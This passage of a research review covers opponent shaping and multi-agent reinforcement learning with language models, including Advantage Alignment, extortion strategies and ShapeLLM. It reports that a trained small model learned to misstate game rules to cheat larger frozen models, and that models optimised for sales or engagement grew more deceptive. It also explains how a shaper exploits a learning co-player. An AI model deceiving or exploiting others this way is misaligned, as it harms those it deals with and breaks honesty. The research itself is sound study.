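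To test the value of context, Khan and colleagues had the opponent stop learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. SHAPER averaged −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 when they erased its memory between episodes. Context isn't always necessary, because a long episode contains enough history to work out the opponent's current policy. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, erasing the memory eliminated SHAPER's advantage when episodes lasted two rounds but had no effect when they lasted 100.

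SHAPER played against a naive learner in a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and then play according to the mix they hold. Early on, SHAPER picked up most of the tokens, especially the "defect" ones. This left its opponent with "cooperate" tokens, which earned it some reward, and it learned to prefer them. Both players benefited from the shaping. SHAPER ended up with 22.4 points per episode and the naive learner with 21.5, whereas two naive learners training together got 5.6 each.

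Khan and colleagues also found flaws in the Coin Game. An agent without memory did as well as SHAPER, because the positions of the agents and coins often reveal which agent just took which coin. A trained agent could also take every coin before an untrained opponent reached it, and so keep the opponent from learning. High scores in this game, including those of M-FOS, are therefore weak evidence of shaping.

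### Advantage Alignment: shaping with ordinary gradients

Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, requires neither second derivatives nor a long series of opponent updates. It makes two assumptions about the opponent: it learns to maximise its own return, and it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected return. *LOQA* (2024) had already used the second assumption. (This β multiplies Q, whereas the β of the KL penalty divides it.)

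The derivation has four steps:

1. An agent would benefit from making an opponent's action more likely if that action came with a high advantage for the agent itself.
2. By the second assumption, an action becomes more likely when its expected return for the opponent rises.
3. That return depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the agent becomes more likely to take a later action that is good for the opponent, the return rises in proportion to the opponent's advantage in that later round.
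4. Collecting all the terms that involve the agent's action in round t gives a product of two factors: the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds and the opponent's advantage in round t.

Let A_t be the agent's advantage in round t and B_t the opponent's. The algorithm replaces A_t in the usual policy gradient, or in PPO, with

A*_t = A_t + βγ × (γA_t−1 + γ²A_t−2 + …) × B_t

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the opponent. If the agent's only earlier advantage was +1, in the previous round, the total is

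−0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 1) × 1 = −0.5 + 0.81 = +0.31

so the update makes cooperation more likely, although it costs the agent something now. If the earlier advantage was −1, the total is −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31, and cooperation becomes less likely. These advantages take both players' moves into account, so a round in which the opponent cooperates tends to have a positive one. If defection has the opposite advantages, +0.5 for the agent and −1 for the opponent, the four possible totals are as follows.

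| Agent's advantage in the previous round | Total for cooperating | Total for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| −1 | −1.31 | +1.31 |

An agent that can see the previous moves therefore learns to reciprocate, rewarding good treatment and punishing bad treatment. The influence of the past fades. In this example, a single advantage of +1 still favours cooperation five rounds later, but not six.

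Duque and colleagues trained agents with this rule on 16-round games. Averaged over ten runs, the agents' behavior was close to tit-for-tat in all of the games. In a bargaining game, PPO agents learned to demand everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by agents that always defected.

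Advantage Alignment was also tested in a seven-player harvesting game with the same dilemma as OpenHarvest. On a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a baseline trained to exploit the others gets 1, it scored 1.63 and the next best method scored 0.94. The 1.63 is from the best of ten runs, so it shows what the method can achieve but not how reliably. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for several players, which adds one product for each of the other players.

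The method takes hardly more computation than ordinary PPO, which is one reason Piche and colleagues chose it for language models. But the agent has to estimate the opponent's advantages, which normally requires seeing the opponent's rewards. Duque and colleagues made each player's valuations public in the bargaining game because otherwise their agents would have had information that the PPO agents lacked.

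The derivation of Advantage Alignment also omits one minus the probability of the opponent's action, a factor that *LOQA* keeps. If an opponent cooperates with probability 0.99, this factor is 0.01 for cooperation, reflecting how little more likely that action can become. Advantage Alignment may therefore overestimate its influence on opponents that almost always choose the same action, such as a language model whose prior heavily favours one move.

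Duque and colleagues prove that their extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so the method does not disturb a stable outcome. But constant mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term does not move two agents away from it if they start exactly there. The successful experiments depended on starting somewhere else.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

An agent that can shape its opponent won't necessarily make both players better off. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes William Press and Freeman Dyson's 2012 discovery that a player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can force a linear relationship between the two players' scores, using a simple strategy based only on the previous round. An extortion strategy uses this to make its own gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of the other player's. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple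 groups in hypernetworks* calls this multiple the extortion factor, and when it is 1, the strategy becomes tit-for-tat.

Take the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 from the start of this report and a factor of 2. One such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

- 0.8 after both players cooperated
- 0.5 after it defected and the other player cooperated
- 0.3 after it cooperated and the other player defected
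- 0 after both defected.

Against a player who always cooperates, the strategy ends up cooperating in five rounds out of seven. It averages 3.29 points per round and the other player 2.14, so their gains over mutual defection are 2.29 and 1.14. If the other player always defects, both get 1. The other player therefore does best by always cooperating, although this yields much less than the 3 points each would get from mutual cooperation. A naive learner follows its own reward, so it learns to cooperate fully.

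M-FOS learned this kind of strategy by itself when Lu and colleagues trained it against an opponent that always calculated its best reply to M-FOS's next policy. The two players' scores fell close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS.

If two players both use the strategy above and never change it, each one's gain has to be twice the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so both players end up defecting. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that learning changes this outcome. They first trained agents against naive learners, and the agents learned to extort the learners, even when the agents started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because each one's attempt at extortion rewarded the other for cooperating more.

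This worked only when the group contained both naive learners and agents trained to shape them. The shaping agents then learned to cooperate with each other, whereas groups made up only of shaping agents remained stuck in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent learns that reciprocity is beneficial by watching others change in response to it, but in a group of only shaping agents, no agent updates its policy during the series of episodes that the others observe. Shaping agents thus need naive learners as an incentive to stop defecting and other shaping agents as an incentive to stop extorting.

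The same idea explains an odd result with LOLA. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few updates ahead, but did badly when they looked many updates ahead. A fresh naive learner trained against one of the policies learned with the long look-ahead gave in to extortion, so the two LOLA agents had been trying to extort each other and had not learned to defect unconditionally. With a short look-ahead, the opponent each agent imagines stays close to the real one, which is itself a shaper and resists.

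Meulemans and colleagues also identified a practical difficulty. A naive learner usually updates its policy on a batch of games played in parallel, so a single move has little effect on the update, but the update then affects every game in the batch. Their algorithm, COALA-PG, adds up these effects. The same recurrent network ended up defecting when trained with M-FOS's update rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode. In a two-player version of Cleanup, a small grid-world game, COALA-PG agents again exploited naive learners and cooperated with each other. However, naive learners starting from scratch learned this game too slowly to be shaped, so the researchers had to handle them differently.

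Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a way around this. Their agents played half of their 100-round games against each other and half against fixed opponents with random policies. The agents weren't told which opponent they faced, so they learned to infer it and adapt within a game. This in-context adaptation replaced the naive learner's updates. A new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to extort it, and two such extortioners trained together moved towards cooperation. Agents trained on the full mix ended up cooperating, whereas agents that knew their opponent's identity, or played only each other, ended up defecting.

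Weis and colleagues suggest that the result will extend to large pretrained models, since these also adapt in context, but their agents were small networks trained only on this game. Extortion also requires an opponent that changes its play to earn more, which not every language model does. For example, an extortioner would get little out of GPT-5 Nano, which nearly always defected in Affonso's experiment.

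### What each method needs to know

A newer method, DUOS, needs very little information about its opponent during play. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to act as the learning rule. After each match, the network uses the agent's own experience and payoffs to adjust the agent's policy. DUOS had the best average score in tournaments across five small games. It also did best against copies of itself, but this is less surprising, because in those games the training rewarded each copy for the pair's average score.

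The table compares what the methods assume about the opponent. The last column lists the kinds of policy or network used in the experiments, all far smaller than a language model.

| Method | Opponent's learning rule | Opponent's rewards | Timescale | Policies and networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | A gradient step of known size on its own return; also needs its weights or a fitted model of them | Needed | Looks one update ahead in its basic form | Five probabilities; a recurrent network with 32 units |
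| M-FOS | Any rule, if the agent can train against many learners that use it | Not needed in matrix games | Opponent updates after every episode; the meta-policy stays fixed for the whole series | Five probabilities; small networks with 16 units |
| SHAPER | As for M-FOS | Not needed | As for M-FOS | Tables of probabilities; recurrent networks |
| Advantage Alignment | Maximises its own return and favours actions in proportion to exp(βQ) | Needed to estimate its advantages | No separation; both agents can update together | Recurrent networks; a transformer with a memory of 30 steps |
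| COALA-PG | Any rule it can observe at work; naive learners must be part of the group | Not needed | Naive learners update after each batch of episodes, the shaper only after a series of batches | Five probabilities; recurrent networks |
| DUOS | Not needed during play; trained against naive learners, copies of itself and fixed strategies | Not needed during play | Both update after every match; the learning rule itself stays fixed | Small networks |

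## Training language models together by reinforcement learning

The naive learners in the previous section started from random policies and usually ended in mutual defection. Many language models already cooperate before any training in a game, so a pair of them might keep cooperating when both learn from reward. The main direct tests use open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are small enough to train together.

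### Three games that reward greed

In a study first published in November 2025 and since revised, Piche and colleagues trained pairs of language models in three games. Each game lasts ten rounds, and each agent tries to maximise its own points.

- In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 5 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. The prompt calls the moves A and B.
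- In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. In every round, each player has a new value between 1 and 20 for each kind of item, and both can see all the values. They simultaneously propose how many to keep. If the proposals for an item add up to more than ten, the program divides the items in proportion to the proposals.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each privately receives a hand (rock, paper or scissors), and the coins are worth more to the player whose hand wins. The players exchange messages before they make their proposals, so they can find out who values the coins more only by telling each other the truth.

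Suppose that in one round of Split No-Comm, ten hats are worth 15 points each to one player and 5 to the other. If both players demand all ten, each gets five, and they score 75 and 25 points. If the player who values the hats more gets them all, the scores are 150 and 0. If the values are swapped in another round and each player gives way when the other values the hats more, each earns 150 points over the two rounds, compared with 100 if both always demand all ten. But in any single round, the player who values the hats less gains 25 points by demanding all ten instead of giving way.

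### The drift towards greedy play

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. In the prisoner's dilemma, all four began with higher average rewards than constant defection earns, then drifted towards defection as they trained. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before ending up playing greedily. The Llama and Gemma models scored poorly at first and went straight to greedy play, so they may never have had a cooperative strategy in those games.

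In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to demand as much as possible of every item, even when the other player valued it more. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands and then both demanded all ten coins. Honesty did not lower their rewards, because neither agent used the information.

The payoffs explain why a cooperative start gave so little protection. If the other player cooperates with probability q whatever the agent does, the agent earns 1 + q points more per round by defecting than by cooperating in this prisoner's dilemma, so it gains more from defecting when the other player cooperates more often. Cooperating can earn the agent more only if the other player responds to it.

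The training also used a KL penalty of zero or close to it, so little kept the models near their starting point. The drift therefore shows the effect of training almost entirely on reward, and a larger penalty could preserve more of the original cooperation.

### A small model that learned to cheat a larger one

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with its reasoning effort set to low. The small model learned to exploit the large one, partly by misstating the rules. For example, when it held the losing hand of scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beats rock and propose a larger share for itself, and the frozen model would accept. In one published game, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning worked through the arithmetic but did not address whether the message might be false.

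A run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, had a similar result. The trained agent played badly at first, began to exploit its opponent after about 150 training steps, and then steadily increased its lead. There was only one run because the commercial model was slow and expensive to use.

These agents lied, whereas agents that trained together were honest, probably because a lie helps only if the other player acts on it. The frozen models acted on the lies and could not learn from being cheated, while the small model could practise against the same opponent throughout the experiment. The result shows that such practice can uncover a weakness in a much larger model, but not that the small model is the better negotiator in general. The larger models might also have noticed a false claim about rock, paper, scissors if they had reasoned more.

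Similar behaviour has appeared in settings closer to ordinary business. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deception and disinformation increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

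### What Advantage Alignment changed

To prevent the drift, Piche and colleagues trained the models with Advantage Alignment, which adjusts each update according to how the agent has fared so far and how its action affects the other player. They made three main adaptations for language models:

- The algorithm estimates advantages by comparing an agent's return from each round onwards across games with the same random seed, and so with the same hands or values.
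- All the tokens an agent writes in a turn receive the same credit.
- Agents play some of their games against stored earlier versions of themselves.

The comparison between games is rough. Two games with the same hands can have different histories by round 8, and an agent in the middle of a feud may get a low return whatever it does next. The advantage estimate for its next move then partly reflects earlier moves. Piche and colleagues name better advantage estimates as a goal for future work.

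They also had to tune β, the strength of the extra term. When β is zero, the method reduces to ordinary training, and agents become greedy. If β is too large, an agent can increase the extra term by doing badly itself, because the term multiplies two advantages and is positive when both are negative. They chose the smallest value that reliably led away from greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

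In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to play tit-for-tat. The table compares what perfect tit-for-tat and the two constant policies earn per round over ten rounds with these payoffs.

| Policy | Against itself | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Constant defection | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

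Eight trained agents had average scores close to those in the last row. The agent loses a little against a defector because it cooperates in the first round.

Split No-Comm produced a less forgiving strategy in the study's first version, which used simpler values. The agents achieved about 86% of the gains from full cooperation, but a single defection could make them defect for the rest of the game. In one example from the revised study, an agent punishes a defection for two rounds and then cooperates again.

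Players have to talk in Trust-and-Split, so no simple script can play it, and the researchers trained the opponents for this test instead. Agents trained on their own points became defectors, and agents trained on the sum of both players' points became cooperators. The cooperators earned the maximum with each other, but the defectors took everything from them. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with the cooperators and with each other, and they almost always defected against the defectors.

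The researchers tested whether the stored opponents alone could produce this behaviour by keeping them and setting β to zero. The agents did not learn to cooperate in any of the three runs, so the extra term was necessary in this set-up. Weis and colleagues got cooperation without such a term, but they mixed learning agents with fixed opponents that followed random policies. Earlier versions of one language model are probably much more alike than those opponents, so an agent has less reason to work out which one it is playing against.

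The most demanding test of the Advantage Alignment agent was to freeze it and train a new agent against it with the ordinary method. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano had failed this test, but against the Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against tit-for-tat loses more in the next round than it gains in the current one, so selfish training favors cooperation. The test does not prove that the agent can't be exploited, because only one kind of learner was trained against it.

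### Failed runs and the information the method needs

Training did not always work. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended with the rewards of constant defection. Two runs of Split No-Comm did the same, and a third ended slightly below the maximum. One run of the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. When Piche and colleagues tried Olmo 3, another open model, training diverged.

Some of these failures seem to be technical. One program generates the games and another computes the updates, and in the poor runs the two began to assign different probabilities to the same text. The updates became unreliable, and the models drifted away from normal language and stopped following the required answer format. Better software might prevent this, but for now the method is less dependable than its average scores suggest.

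Advantage Alignment also needs the other agent's advantages during training. These are easy to compute when one experimenter controls both agents and knows both sets of rewards. A company training its agent against a competitor's would have to guess the other agent's rewards. After training, the agent no longer needs this information, because it chooses its moves from the conversation alone.

### Menus of options and separate adapters

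A small language model may fail at a spatial game before cooperation becomes an issue. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) put seven copies of a frozen Qwen3-4B into Cleanup, a game in which players must clean a river for apples to grow. In 5,250 decisions, the model fired its cleaning beam 95.8% of the time and otherwise did nothing. It never moved or turned, and the team ate no apples. In one case, an agent facing west fired into the sand when the dirt was to the north.

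Reinforcement learning with the same basic actions raised the beam's share to 98.4%, but the model still earned no reward. Groups in which every attempt earns zero provide no information about the task for group-relative training. Mao and Perrault argue that training also strengthened the model's existing habit, because only sampled actions can receive credit. The rise of 2.6 points is weak evidence for this, since it comes from one run and groups with equal rewards shouldn't push the policy in either direction.

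The model picks a lettered option from a menu. Each option is a short behaviour with a target, such as "clean dirt at (4, 5)". Ordinary code then finds the shortest path, turns the agent to face the right way and carries out the action. The program hides options that cannot currently work. It also shuffles the letters for every decision, because the models tend to favour A.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a library of options for each game after reading the game's source code. The researchers then had agents choose options at random and recorded which ones failed. The program hides an option in a given situation only if it failed there at least five times and never succeeded. For example, it learned to hide "start cooking" when the pot is empty. In the cooking game Overcooked, 4,000 random episodes took about 70 seconds on one processor core and produced 36 rules for hiding options. When a frozen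 language model chose the options instead, its episodes produced only two rules, because the model kept repeating the same few actions and never reached the later stages of cooking.

A menu alone was not enough for the harder games, where agents need different roles. Mao and Perrault gave each agent its own low-rank adapter and updated it only on that agent's decisions. If the agents shared an adapter, one agent's experience of cleaning and another's experience of eating would change the same weights, and all the agents would keep behaving alike.

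The next table compares versions of Qwen3-4B. The scores are the team's apples in Cleanup and Commons Harvest and its deliveries in Overcooked.

| Version | Cleanup | Overcooked | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, basic actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen, menu | 0 | 0.2 | 76.6 |
| Trained, basic actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, written commands instead of a menu | 59.7 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Trained, menu, one shared adapter | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90.4 |
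| Trained, menu, separate adapters | 93.3 | 6.8 | 95.7 |

The researchers trained each trained version only once, using an earlier menu whose filters they had chosen by hand. The full method also worked in five runs with each of four small models, though the results in Cleanup varied widely between runs.

In Cleanup, both the menu and the separate adapters seem necessary for a high score. In Commons Harvest, where agents don't need different roles, the menu accounts for most of the improvement. Mao and Perrault did not train an agent from scratch with the same menus, so their results do not show how much the language model's prior knowledge contributed. The menu also contains knowledge of each game, and it can use facts about the game that the agent cannot see.

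### High reward without cooperation

The training method in Mao and Perrault's experiment adapts one that Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed for pairs of models that write text or code together. All the agents in a team received the team's total reward, so an agent that cleaned the river gained as much from each apple as the agent that ate it. The position paper *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) objects that this removes the conflict that makes cooperation difficult, since "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays". The experiment therefore tests coordination and provides little evidence about whether an agent would sacrifice its own reward for others.

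Even so, a rising reward did not always mean that the agents were working together. In one Overcooked layout, each cook can reach everything needed to make soup. Mao and Perrault found that one agent did most of the work there while the other chose to wait 72% of the time, and neither ever passed anything to the other. When each agent was placed alone in the kitchen, one delivered four soups and the other two. Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler, which may be slightly too strong. The pair delivered more soups together than either did alone, so the agent that mostly waited probably contributed something.

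In another layout, one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window, so they have to pass things across a counter. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups on average, and each agent alone delivered none. This result is much better evidence of coordination. Removing the partner to see whether the agent still succeeds is a test simple enough to use in many other games.

In Commons Harvest, an apple patch dies if the agents eat its last apple. The frozen model with a menu emptied all six patches by about step 200. After training, about 2.5 patches survived to the end, at step 400, because roughly two agents harvested while the others waited. The reward rose 28% in this test, from 76.7 to 98.3 apples, though Mao and Perrault call it nearly flat. From the reward alone, a reader could tell that the team had improved but not how.

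In Cleanup, three agents became eaters, three became cleaners and one barely moved, although nobody had assigned them roles. The researchers checked this division in only one training run.

### Self-play in competitive games

Games with a winner and a loser pose a different problem for training, because an agent needs opponents that improve along with it. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. They then tested it on Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em and a larger version of Hanabi, which are similar but harder.

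MARSHAL changes group-relative training in two ways. Ordinary training gives every move in a game the same advantage, whereas MARSHAL sums the rewards from each turn onwards, so a move gets no credit for earlier rewards. It also computes averages separately for each role. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe wins more often, and a shared average would make that player's moves look better than they are.

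The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em and 22.9% in the larger Hanabi, neither of which it had practised. Self-play also carried over to new games better than training against a fixed expert. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against the expert scored 88.0 in that game when it moved first, compared with 75.3 after self-play. But it scored 20.4 in Connect Four and 12.2 in the larger Hanabi, compared with 30.7 and 29.8 after self-play. A model trained on the tiny poker game against a fixed expert scored zero in all the other games, including Leduc Hold'em, a larger form of poker, probably because it had lost the ability to play them.

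Yuan and colleagues then tested the model on mathematics and science questions, both alone and in two systems where several copies talk to each other. The copies debate in one system and work together in the other, AutoGen. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over seven tests.

| Setting | Before training | After training on all three games |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 60.7 | 62.8 |
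| Debate | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| AutoGen | 79.1 | 82.2 |

Some of the larger gains are less impressive than they look. The score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by ten percentage points in AutoGen, but the test has only 30 problems, so this is three more correct answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model's score after training rose from 37.9% to 45.5% in debates but fell from 39.4% to 34.9% when it answered alone.

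Yuan and colleagues also suggest that competitive games teach skills for debate and cooperative games teach skills for teamwork, but the evidence for this is weak. In AutoGen, the model trained only on poker and the model trained only on Hanabi had the same average score, 81.5%. The results suggest that playing games can slightly improve reasoning outside the games. They don't show how this training affects cooperation, because the players in every game studied either have directly opposed interests or share a score.

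### Cooperation after ordinary post-training

A model can also become less cooperative without any training in games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of seven small open models: after pretraining, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas with each other.

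In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, with the last 40 rounds visible in the prompt, the models that had only been pretrained cooperated about 54% of the time. The rate was about 14% after training on example answers and about 10% after the final training stage. These later stages reduced cooperation here, although Piche and colleagues credit them with giving models human-like social norms.

However, the pretrained models' 54% cooperation rate hardly changed with the benefits of cooperation, so they may have been choosing almost at random between the two moves. If so, losing that cooperation would not mean losing a real inclination to cooperate. The pretrained models did respond to payoffs in a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, as their rate of volunteering fell from 81% to 70% when the cost of volunteering rose.

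The later training stages also made the models' cooperation drop more when they saw a longer history. Showing 40 rounds instead of two lowered average cooperation across six games by about 1 percentage point for the pretrained models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points after the final stage. This may be because a longer record contains more defections to retaliate against. Further training doesn't always reduce cooperation, though. In one model with more published stages, a later round of reinforcement learning on following instructions made it more cooperative again.

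### From small models to frontier models

Frontier models start from very different priors. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this without changing any weights. An agent could earn 0.35 points by answering its own question or pay a fee to discover a danger that threatened another agent. In one experiment, scripted partners ensured that helping led to team success, and the agent received a known share of a 1-point reward. With a fee of 0.10, for example, helping earned the agent more than answering only if its share was above 0.45.

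GPT-5.6 Sol always helped when its share was just above the break-even point and never when it was just below. With scripted partners, Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lost it points, even though it had calculated the payoffs correctly. But when its partners were not scripted, it helped only 5.6% of the time with a fee of 0.15, and never with a fee of 0.40.

Agents drift toward greedy play because an update based only on an agent's own points gives no weight to anyone else's, unless the others' reactions affect those points. This mechanism does not depend on the model's size. A strong prior may not prevent the drift. If a model makes the selfish choice 2.1% of the time, as Fable 5 did with scripted partners, a group of 64 attempts at the same decision has a 74% chance of including at least one selfish choice that training could reinforce.

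Training could instead strengthen cooperation if the models reciprocate enough. With the payoffs of Piche and colleagues and a discount factor of 0.9, defecting once against a cooperative partner gains 2 points now and loses 2.7r points in the next round, where r is the partner's reciprocity, as in the previous section. Cooperation therefore earns more when r is above about 0.74. Claude Opus 4.6 had an r of about 0.88 in Affonso's experiment. If it behaved the same way in this game, ordinary training of two copies could strengthen their cooperation from the start. The drift in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters doesn't rule this out.

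Other findings depend more on scale. A frontier model probably wouldn't fire a cleaning beam into the sand thousands of times, so it may not need a menu of options. It might also notice a false claim about the rules that GPT-OSS-120B missed at low reasoning effort. But the attacker in that experiment was a 7B model trained for about 56 hours on a single graphics processor, and a larger attacker might find subtler lies.

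According to *Same Method, Different Task*, the infrastructure for training many agents together already exists at large scale. How the agents treat each other also depends on which rewards developers use. Agents that share a team reward have no reason to become greedy towards each other, though one may still leave the work to another. Agents that bargain for different customers would have conflicting goals, much like the players in Trust-and-Split.

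## Shaping a co-player that is still learning

Piche and colleagues used opponent shaping to make two language models reciprocate, and both players gained. An agent can also use shaping for its own benefit, by rewarding a co-player for habits that later make the co-player lose points. A language model can acquire such habits through weight updates after a game or through in-context adaptation during the game. Experiments with small language models show that a shaper can exploit learning through weight updates. The clearest evidence about in-context adaptation comes from networks far smaller than any language model.

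### ShapeLLM: steering weight updates

At the ICLR 2026 conference, Garcia Segura and colleagues presented the first study of opponent shaping between language models. Both players start from Gemma 2 2B, and each chooses a move by writing a single token, such as "C" or "D". A player that writes anything else gets one point less than the worst legal outcome, and the round is left out of the game's history.

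Their method, ShapeLLM, follows M-FOS and SHAPER in treating the opponent's learning as part of one longer game. Training consists of trials, which work as follows:

1. The two agents play an episode of 20 rounds, in five parallel games.
2. The opponent, a naive learner, updates its weights with PPO to increase its return from that episode.
3. The agents play four more episodes, and the opponent updates after each one.
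4. The shaper updates its own weights only when the trial is over, to increase its total reward from all five episodes.

The shaper has no access to the opponent's weights or learning rule. Its prompt gives the payoffs and the previous round's moves, which is all the information the opponent gets, plus a running count of outcomes since the trial began, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The count replaces SHAPER's recurrent memory and roughly summarizes how the opponent has behaved across episodes.

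### Results in five games

The experiments used the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and four other games:

- In matching pennies, the winner of each round takes a point from the loser.
- In Chicken, two players who swerve get 2 points each. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. A crash costs both of them 5.
- In the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 4 each, and a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare earns 3 if the other player goes for the stag and 1 if both hunt hares.
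- A modified prisoner's dilemma gives the shaper 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3. Its opponent's payoffs stay the same.

The table shows average points per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
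| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Chicken, every pair of naive learners ended with one player going straight and the other swerving, but which player swerved varied between runs. The shaper swerved only rarely from early in training, and its opponent learned to swerve.

Random play in matching pennies guarantees an average of zero, so an opponent that loses nearly every round must have become predictable. The shaper won equally often with heads and with tails, so the opponent was still using both moves, but the shaper could predict which one was coming. For this game, Garcia Segura and colleagues had cut the naive learner's learning rate to a tenth of its usual value because the learner otherwise settled on a fixed move. The shaper's rate was about 2.4 times as high as its opponent's, so part of its advantage may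 come from learning faster.

The last two games show that shaping can help both players. In nine out of ten runs of the stag hunt, two naive learners ended up hunting hares, whereas every run with a shaper ended with both players hunting stags. The shaper was as selfish as in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt its best outcome was also its opponent's best.

The modified prisoner's dilemma needs more careful interpretation because its extra reward makes mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome. The shaper earns most by copying its opponent, since cooperating with a cooperator earns 6 while defecting earns 4, and defecting against a defector earns 1 while cooperating earns 0. An opponent facing a copier does best by cooperating. Two naive learners with the same payoffs still ended in mutual defection, so the changed incentive was not enough without shaping. With the ordinary payoffs,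 however, the same method led to exploitation.

The exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma was robust to changes in the opponent's initial behaviour and in the prompt. The shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, although it had to cooperate for longer with the less cooperative ones before it could exploit them. When the prompt showed the payoffs in a table, the shaper earned 3.50 and its opponent 0.53. A summary of the conference version of the study by Garcia Segura and colleagues reports that shaping also worked with Llama 3.2 1B. However, the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent, because the default settings gave very different results from run to run. An attacker with only one attempt against a real competitor might do worse.

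### One opponent throughout training

M-FOS and SHAPER face a fresh learner at the start of each trial (a series of episodes), so they learn to handle new opponents of a given kind. The ShapeLLM paper describes no such reset. Both players get their initial policies when training begins, and the final test pairs each shaper with the opponent it trained with. The shaper's count of outcomes restarts in every trial, but the opponent's weights apparently carry over. If each of the 200–300 training epochs is one trial, the same opponent updates its weights 1,000–1,500 times.

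This is more realistic than the earlier methods in one way, because nobody can restart a competitor's model hundreds of times. But it also means the shaper has learned to exploit one particular opponent over one long series of games. The results don't show whether it could exploit a new learner, or how many games that would take.

Not resetting the opponent between trials also changes what the shaper learns. The shaper is trained only on reward from the current trial, so it gets no credit for changes in the opponent that raise its reward in later trials. It still benefits from those changes, because each trial starts with the opponent as the previous trial left it.

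### Why the opponent keeps cooperating

The opponent's score of 0.10 shows that it is not playing a best response, since it could earn at least 1 point per round by always defecting. Under extortion, by contrast, the other player's best reply is to cooperate. Explaining how a learner can end up playing this way requires looking at how training proceeded.

Garcia Segura and colleagues describe three phases. In the first, the shaper starts out cooperating often and then sharply cuts back. In the second, it holds its cooperation steady, which keeps the opponent cooperating. In the third, it slowly reduces its cooperation to almost nothing.

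Suppose that in the middle phase the shaper cooperates 60% of the time after the opponent cooperates and 20% after it defects. An opponent that always cooperates then averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points per round, and one that always defects averages 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. Cooperation scores slightly higher, so the opponent learns to cooperate. Once it does so in nearly every round, the shaper can lower the 60% to 3%. Cooperating then earns only 0.09 points per round. Defecting would earn more than ten times as much, but the opponent can discover this only by defecting.

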